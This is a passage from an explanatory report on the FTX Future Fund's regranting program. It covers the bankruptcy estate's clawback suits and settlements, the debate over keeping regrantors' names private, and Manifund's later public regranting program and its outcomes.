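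The estate reached two larger settlements, neither over a regrant. In one, Effective Ventures, the pair of charities that then housed 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, paid $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The examiner's $70 million probably includes this payment, which would account for more than a third of it.

The charity evaluator GiveWell paid back a smaller share. It had received $1.5 million of FTX's money through an intermediary, the New Venture Fund, and had passed it on to its recommended charities in May 2022. The estate proposed that GiveWell and the intermediary each repay half, less their costs, and GiveWell returned $625,000 in May 2024. It used its own unrestricted funds, and the agreement protected the charities that had received the money. The estate was therefore willing to seek repayment from organizations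 beyond the first recipient, at least when the sum was large and the organization could pay.

### The suit over Lightcone's grants

In May 2024 the estate sued the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills and was Lightcone's legal sponsor. PacerMonitor's docket, *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024), also lists two Lightcone entities and the FTX Foundation as defendants. The suit concerned about $5 million, of which roughly $4 million was grants and the rest was a deposit that FTX had paid toward a property purchase. Habryka said the company that handled the sale still held the deposit, and that Lightcone had never owned it.

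Before the suit, Lightcone offered to settle for about $700,000 of the roughly $900,000 it held in assets and cash, but the estate refused without making a counteroffer. On the advice of several lawyers, Lightcone had also ignored some of the estate's earlier messages, which Habryka later considered a mistake.

The two sides settled later that year. Habryka wrote in a fundraising appeal, *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, that Lightcone had returned around half of its Future Fund money and spent another 15 percent on legal fees. If he was counting only the $4 million in grants, Lightcone returned about $2 million and spent about $600,000 on fees. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety, helped provide $1.7 million for the settlement. In exchange, he planned to withhold half of his future donations to Lightcone until the total withheld reached $1.29 million.

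Habryka does not describe any of this money as a regrant. The case was also larger than most regrants, involving six payments to an organization with staff and an interest in property. An individual given $20,000 for a summer of research would have been a far less attractive target for recovery.

### The November 2024 deadline

The estate had two years from the bankruptcy filing to sue, and it does not seem to have obtained an extension. After November 2024, American grantees were probably safe unless the estate had already filed a complaint against them or they had signed a tolling agreement, which pauses the deadline while the two sides negotiate. Neither a demand letter nor informal talks about one paused the deadline.

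Grantees abroad could be slightly less sure that they were safe, because the estate might try to sue under another country's law. One recipient in New Zealand noted that the time limit for suing there was six years, but doubted that FTX's lawyers would hire a local firm to chase a small grant. For most people with small regrants, two years of uncertainty ended when the deadline passed, though no court had decided whether they had been entitled to the money.

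Some recipients gave the money away anyway. One donated an entire grant to GiveWell's top charities and to GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households. Elizabeth spent months emailing the address the estate set up for voluntary returns and got no answer. She then planned to give her remaining money to Feeding America, a network of food banks, because she knew nobody who worked there and FTX had shown little interest in American poverty.

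### Cases that outlasted the deadline

On November 8, 2024, the estate sued Goodly Labs, a nonprofit working on AI, over the foundation's payments of $500,000 in March 2022 and $185,000 that October. Goodly argued that the estate could not reclaim the money because it had come from the foundation, which was not bankrupt. The court papers do not identify either payment as a regrant, but whether the estate could reclaim the foundation's payments also mattered to regrant recipients.

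Chief Judge Karen Owens of the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware rejected this argument in February 2026, in her *Memorandum Order Regarding Defendant's Motion to Dismiss the Complaint*. According to the complaint, Bankman-Fried's circle controlled both FTX and the foundation, funded the foundation mainly with customers' deposits, and moved the money through it to Goodly on the same day. Owens held that, if this was true, the payments could count as transfers of FTX's own property. She also accepted that donations could have furthered the fraud by improving the reputations of the people running it, helping to hide the missing money and attract investors. The reputation argument is therefore risky for grantees, because the same benefit to FTX can serve as evidence of fraud.

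Owens dismissed a claim that Goodly had been unjustly enriched, because the estate had not alleged that Goodly knew of the fraud or did anything wrong. He let the other claims continue without deciding who should win. Still, the ruling suggests that small grantees were wise not to rely on the foundation's separate legal status, and that the deadline had protected them better.

In July 2025 the FTX estate agreed to drop six lawsuits to recover $28.75 million in political donations, according to *FTX Trading Ltd*, Law360's running list of news on the case.

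The estate also opposed a donation that Ross Rheingans-Yoo, a former employee, wanted to make from his bonus. Bankman-Fried had recruited him to help with FTX's charitable giving. Rheingans-Yoo had a claim against the estate for the bonus, and wanted $650,000 of it to go to 1Day Sooner, a nonprofit that represents volunteers in medical trials. This money was part of his pay, whereas regrants came from the Future Fund's own money. On 20 January 2026 Owens ruled that the estate had no credible basis for opposing the donation (Bloomberg Law, *Ex-FTX Employee Can Give Bonus to Effective Altruism Group*, 2026). *FTX Trust Hit With Sanctions After Ch. 11 Donation Fight Loss* (Sullivan, 2026) reported that she said the estate's efforts had harmed everyone involved, and that the estate faced sanctions. Two days after the ruling, the estate gave notice that it would appeal to the federal district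 court in Delaware (Bloomberg Law, *FTX Trust to Appeal Over Ex-Employee's Donation of Bonus Pay*, 2026).

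## Which regrantors are publicly known, and the later program that publishes names

The day after Aschenbrenner and Beckstead announced the regranting program, a reader named Brian Tan asked whether the fund would name its first 21 regrantors. Aschenbrenner answered on 4 March 2022 that the fund did not plan to publish the list for now. The fund does not seem to have published one before it closed.

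### The argument over privacy

Aschenbrenner gave no reason, but readers of the June update debated the question. On 3 July a commenter called quinn asked for a list sorted by subject, so that someone could look up the email address of every regrantor interested in, for example, epistemic institutions. Jeff Kaufman guessed that a public list would bring the regrantors too many requests and make the work frustrating. He added that the fund wanted people to use what they already knew, which was different from appointing more grantmakers.

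Ryan Carey thought a public list would make the system easy to game, and that individual regrantors might fund harmful projects. Gavin Leech gave the example of an applicant who reads a regrantor's whole blog and designs a project to match it. The risk was real because the staff left it to the regrantor to judge a project's quality, so an applicant had to convince only that person.

Leech also worried about friendships, since colleagues in effective altruism are often friends and a known regrantor might suspect that every new acquaintance was after money. A former grantmaker had told him they left the job partly because of flattery. Leech said he would probably decline to be a public grantmaker himself.

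He accepted that privacy had drawbacks too, including nepotism, weak accountability and the effort people put into socializing with the right crowd in the San Francisco Bay Area, but he thought these were smaller. Still, he pointed out that the open call had given strangers another way to reach the fund, and asked how the staff would find such people now that it was over. As a compromise, he suggested that regrantors could anonymously describe what they wanted to fund and attach a form. The staff did not reply. Other readers mostly favored privacy, giving Kaufman's comment 41 points and quinn's request 5.

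The case for secrecy was weaker than those votes suggest. A regrantor's friends and colleagues could often learn about the budget in conversation, and they were best placed to write a proposal the regrantor would like, so secrecy mainly kept out strangers. As late as October, Carson Jones asked under the original announcement whether people seeking money were allowed to approach regrantors, and guessed from the lack of a list that they were not. Secrecy also hid favoritism. The fund published many of its regrants, but a reader who saw that a student had received $20,000 could not tell whether the regrantor was the student's friend or employer.

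### Linchuan Zhang and Manifold Markets

Very few regrantors can be named with confidence. Beckstead and colleagues quoted several regrantors in June 2022 without naming them, and Elizabeth did not identify hers in *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*. Regranting for a later program does not reliably show that someone was a Future Fund regrantor. For example, a 2026 Manifund list includes Aschenbrenner as a past Manifund regrantor, but in 2022 he was on the Future Fund's staff.

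The clearest case is Linchuan Zhang, the Long-Term Future Fund grantmaker who commented under the June update. Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifold Markets, has described how Zhang came to invest in the company. Manifold runs a website where people bet play money on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. Zhang had reviewed an earlier application from Manifold to the Long-Term Future Fund. In March 2022 he told the founders that he was also a Future Fund regrantor and offered to lead their seed round, a young company's first sizeable fundraising from investors. The date suggests Zhang was in the trial group, since the program did not expand until April.

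Zhang offered $250,000 at a valuation cap of $10 million, and a further $750,000 if Manifold raised the same amount from other investors. The deal was a SAFE, or simple agreement for future equity, in which the investor pays at once and receives shares later, usually when the company next sells shares at a fixed price. The money converts to shares at the company's valuation in that sale or at the cap, whichever is lower. If new investors later valued Manifold at $20 million, the first $250,000 would still convert at $10 million and buy about 2.5 percent of the company instead of 1.25 percent.

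The matching condition required other investors to risk $750,000 before the fund put in most of its money. This tested the company's quality, which the fund's screening for harm did not. Chen did not appreciate the condition at the time, but later thought it had forced the founders to learn how to pitch to investors. Manifold presumably met it, because Manifund reported in 2023 that the company had received the full $1 million.

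Bankman-Fried signed the agreement himself and emailed Chen one word, "done!". The equity went to his trading firm, Alameda, so any profit on this regrant would have gone to the firm rather than the foundation. When Alameda went bankrupt, the stake presumably became an asset that its managers could sell to repay creditors.

This investment made up about 3 percent of the $31 million that regrantors had given by mid-June 2022, and Zhang was one of more than 100 regrantors. He already made grants at another fund, although the program favored people without easy access to money. In the July debate, Zhang shared Leech's fear about friendships but doubted that money was clearly worse than the other things people in the movement want from one another, such as jobs, advice and prestige. He did not mention in his comments that he was a regrantor.

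### From a Future Fund grant to Manifund

In March 2022, Manifold also applied to the Future Fund, probably through the open call, for a second project that would let users turn play-money winnings into donations to charity. The fund took eight weeks to decide, instead of its usual two, and gave $500,000. To receive the money, the founders set up a nonprofit, which became Manifund.

Manifund opened a regranting program in 2023, with about $2 million and 14 regrantors, whose budgets ran from $50,000 to $400,000. It copied the Future Fund's basic method but published the names of regrantors and recipients, the amount of each grant, and the regrantor's reasons for making it. Anyone could post a project and ask for money, and anyone could donate to a regrantor whose judgment they trusted. The regrantors were volunteers. Chen suspected that the Future Fund's payments to regrantors had created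 bad incentives and looked bad, and put off the question of pay.

Manifund planned to fund these grants without FTX's money. An anonymous donor had given $1.5 million for regranting, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given roughly $400,000 that Manifund could spend as it liked. By the 2023 launch, Manifund had spent about $120,000 of the Future Fund's $500,000, all on the charity prediction markets. It described the remaining $380,000 or so as in limbo. It called the ethical questions thorny and hoped to avoid them by raising money elsewhere, but it did not rule out using the money for something else. Manifund did not return to the subject in its 2025 and 2026 appeals for regranting money.

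The program has remained small. According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, a public record of its grants, 22 regrantors had given $5.1 million in 331 grants by June 2026. The Future Fund's single regrant to Ought was almost as large as that total. Manifund's 2025 cycle, which ran from that spring to June 2026, produced nearly as many grants as the Future Fund's regrantors had made by mid-June 2022, but Manifund's were far smaller.

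| | Future Fund regrants by mid-June 2022 | Manifund, 2025 cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | More than 100 | 13 |
| Grants | 168 | 146 |
| Total | $31M | $2.0M |
| Average grant | About $185,000 | About $14,000 |
| Most to one recipient | $5M (Ought) | $365,000 (Forethought) |

Forethought, which studies how the world might handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, received about 18 percent of the cycle's money, so Manifund's giving was about as concentrated at the top as the Future Fund's. Regrantors spent nearly all of their $2.1 million, but three of the first ten regrantors Manifund announced for 2025 made none of the cycle's 146 grants. They may have been too busy or have dropped out.

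For 2026 Manifund hoped to raise between $2 million and $5 million. At the upper end it would give $200,000 each to 15 proven regrantors and $50,000 each to 20 more. It also began inviting people to join as regrantors using their own money if they had at least $50,000 to give away. It wanted to recruit Zhang, among others, though it admitted it might be biased because he had backed Manifold.

### What the early grants led to

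Manifund's favorite example is Timaeus, a research group that studies how structure forms inside neural networks as they train. In 2023 four regrantors gave its founders about $143,000, their first research funding. One of the four, Evan Hubinger, had mentored Jesse Hoogland, one of the founders, and knew more about his work than an outside donor could. Hoogland later said the money let the group start months earlier. He was also fairly sure it helped them win later grants, because other funders could read who had supported the work and why.

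Timaeus has since merged with another group, Resolution, and obtained $160 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Manifund's appeal to donors, *Regranting in 2026*, calculates that if the 2023 grants had bought shares, the $143,000 would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the whole regranting budget up to then.

That figure should be discounted heavily. The $160 million shows that a major funder trusts the people involved, but not yet that their research has made AI safer. The calculation also leaves out the chance that Timaeus would have done as well without Manifund. In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, a 2025 assessment for Manifund, Richardson thought the group would probably have found its later funding anyway. The gain may therefore have been a few months' head start, which is still a good return on $143,000.

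Joel Becker made a much smaller grant, with a more direct effect, to Rob Long, an expert on whether AI systems could be conscious. In October 2023 Becker learned that Long was unsure whether to ask for support, and paid $7,200 for five weeks of his research. Long would otherwise have spent the time applying for jobs. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which has raised over $2 million and carried out a welfare evaluation of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4. Becker and Hubinger also gave about $37,000 to ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast that its founder had been running part-time on $35,000 a year. It now has five full-time staff.

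Other grants look less impressive. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, received $335,000 from three regrantors, but it had already raised $2 million elsewhere, and Manifund ranked the grant as less exciting. Neel Nanda and Ryan Kidd gave $9,000 to Leech, who had argued for private regrantors in 2022, for a survey of AI safety research. Open Philanthropy added $5,000 after one of its staff read about the project in a Manifund post, and other donors on the site gave $12,000. Richardson still approved of the grant, but the survey attracted less attention than the previous year's, and Nanda was less sure that it had been a particularly good use of money. Manifund picked most of these cases while raising funds, so they are examples of regranting at its best and weak evidence about a typical grant.

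### Whether publicity caused the predicted harms

Kaufman's flood of requests does not seem to have stopped the program. A few weeks after the first regrantors received their budgets in 2023, Chen worried that they were giving too slowly and hoped publicity would bring them more applications. In the 2025 cycle, Kidd alone made nearly 40 grants, several of them under $1,000 for travel, so at least one busy person could apparently handle many small requests. In its 2026 appeal, *Why self-fund your regranting*, Manifund said its staff planned to search more actively for projects. The site was therefore probably not bringing in enough good ones, though regrantors may still have had to read many bad ones.

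Leech had expected to turn down a public role, but he became a named Manifund regrantor in 2025. He put $97,000 into a feature film about people gradually losing control to AI and published his reasons. The strain on friendships may be real, but it evidently did not stop him from taking the role.

Publicity hurt someone in 2023, in a way the earlier debate had not anticipated. An anonymous commenter asked whether it was corrupt for Manifund to give a $50,000 budget to its engineer, Rachel Weinberg, who had little experience and was in a relationship with Chen. Chen replied that they had recently married, that he had consulted the nonprofit's advisers before hiring her, and that he and Weinberg both had budgets so they could test the site as users would. Weinberg agreed that it looked bad and wrote that she had not wanted the budget at first, but thought making grants had helped her improve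 the site. Another commenter objected that singling her out in public was hurtful.

The complaint was painful for Weinberg, but nobody outside the Future Fund could have made a similar one about its regrantors. Manifund's readers can also see and question other close ties. For example, three regrantors gave $5,000 each to the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, and another regrantor, Thomas Larsen, is on that team. The grants are small and may well be good ones. Readers also noticed that the first group of regrantors came mostly from the Bay Area, and Weinberg agreed that this limited whom they could find.

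It is harder to tell whether applicants tailor proposals to particular regrantors, because a successfully tailored proposal would look like a good match. Published reasons give applicants more to study than a list of names would. They also influence other regrantors. Weinberg and Kidd added money for Timaeus partly because Hubinger had endorsed it. Such influence can help a good project grow quickly, but it makes the regrantors' judgments less independent.

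Publicity also has drawbacks for recipients. When Manifund launched, one commenter thought that a request for medical expenses should not be visible to everyone. Another pointed out that publicity is worse for someone with an unusual name, who is easier to find through a search engine than a John Smith. Chen preferred to publish almost everything, though he put the chance of changing course within a year at about 30 percent. Manifund advised people with sensitive projects to apply to funders that could keep a grant private.
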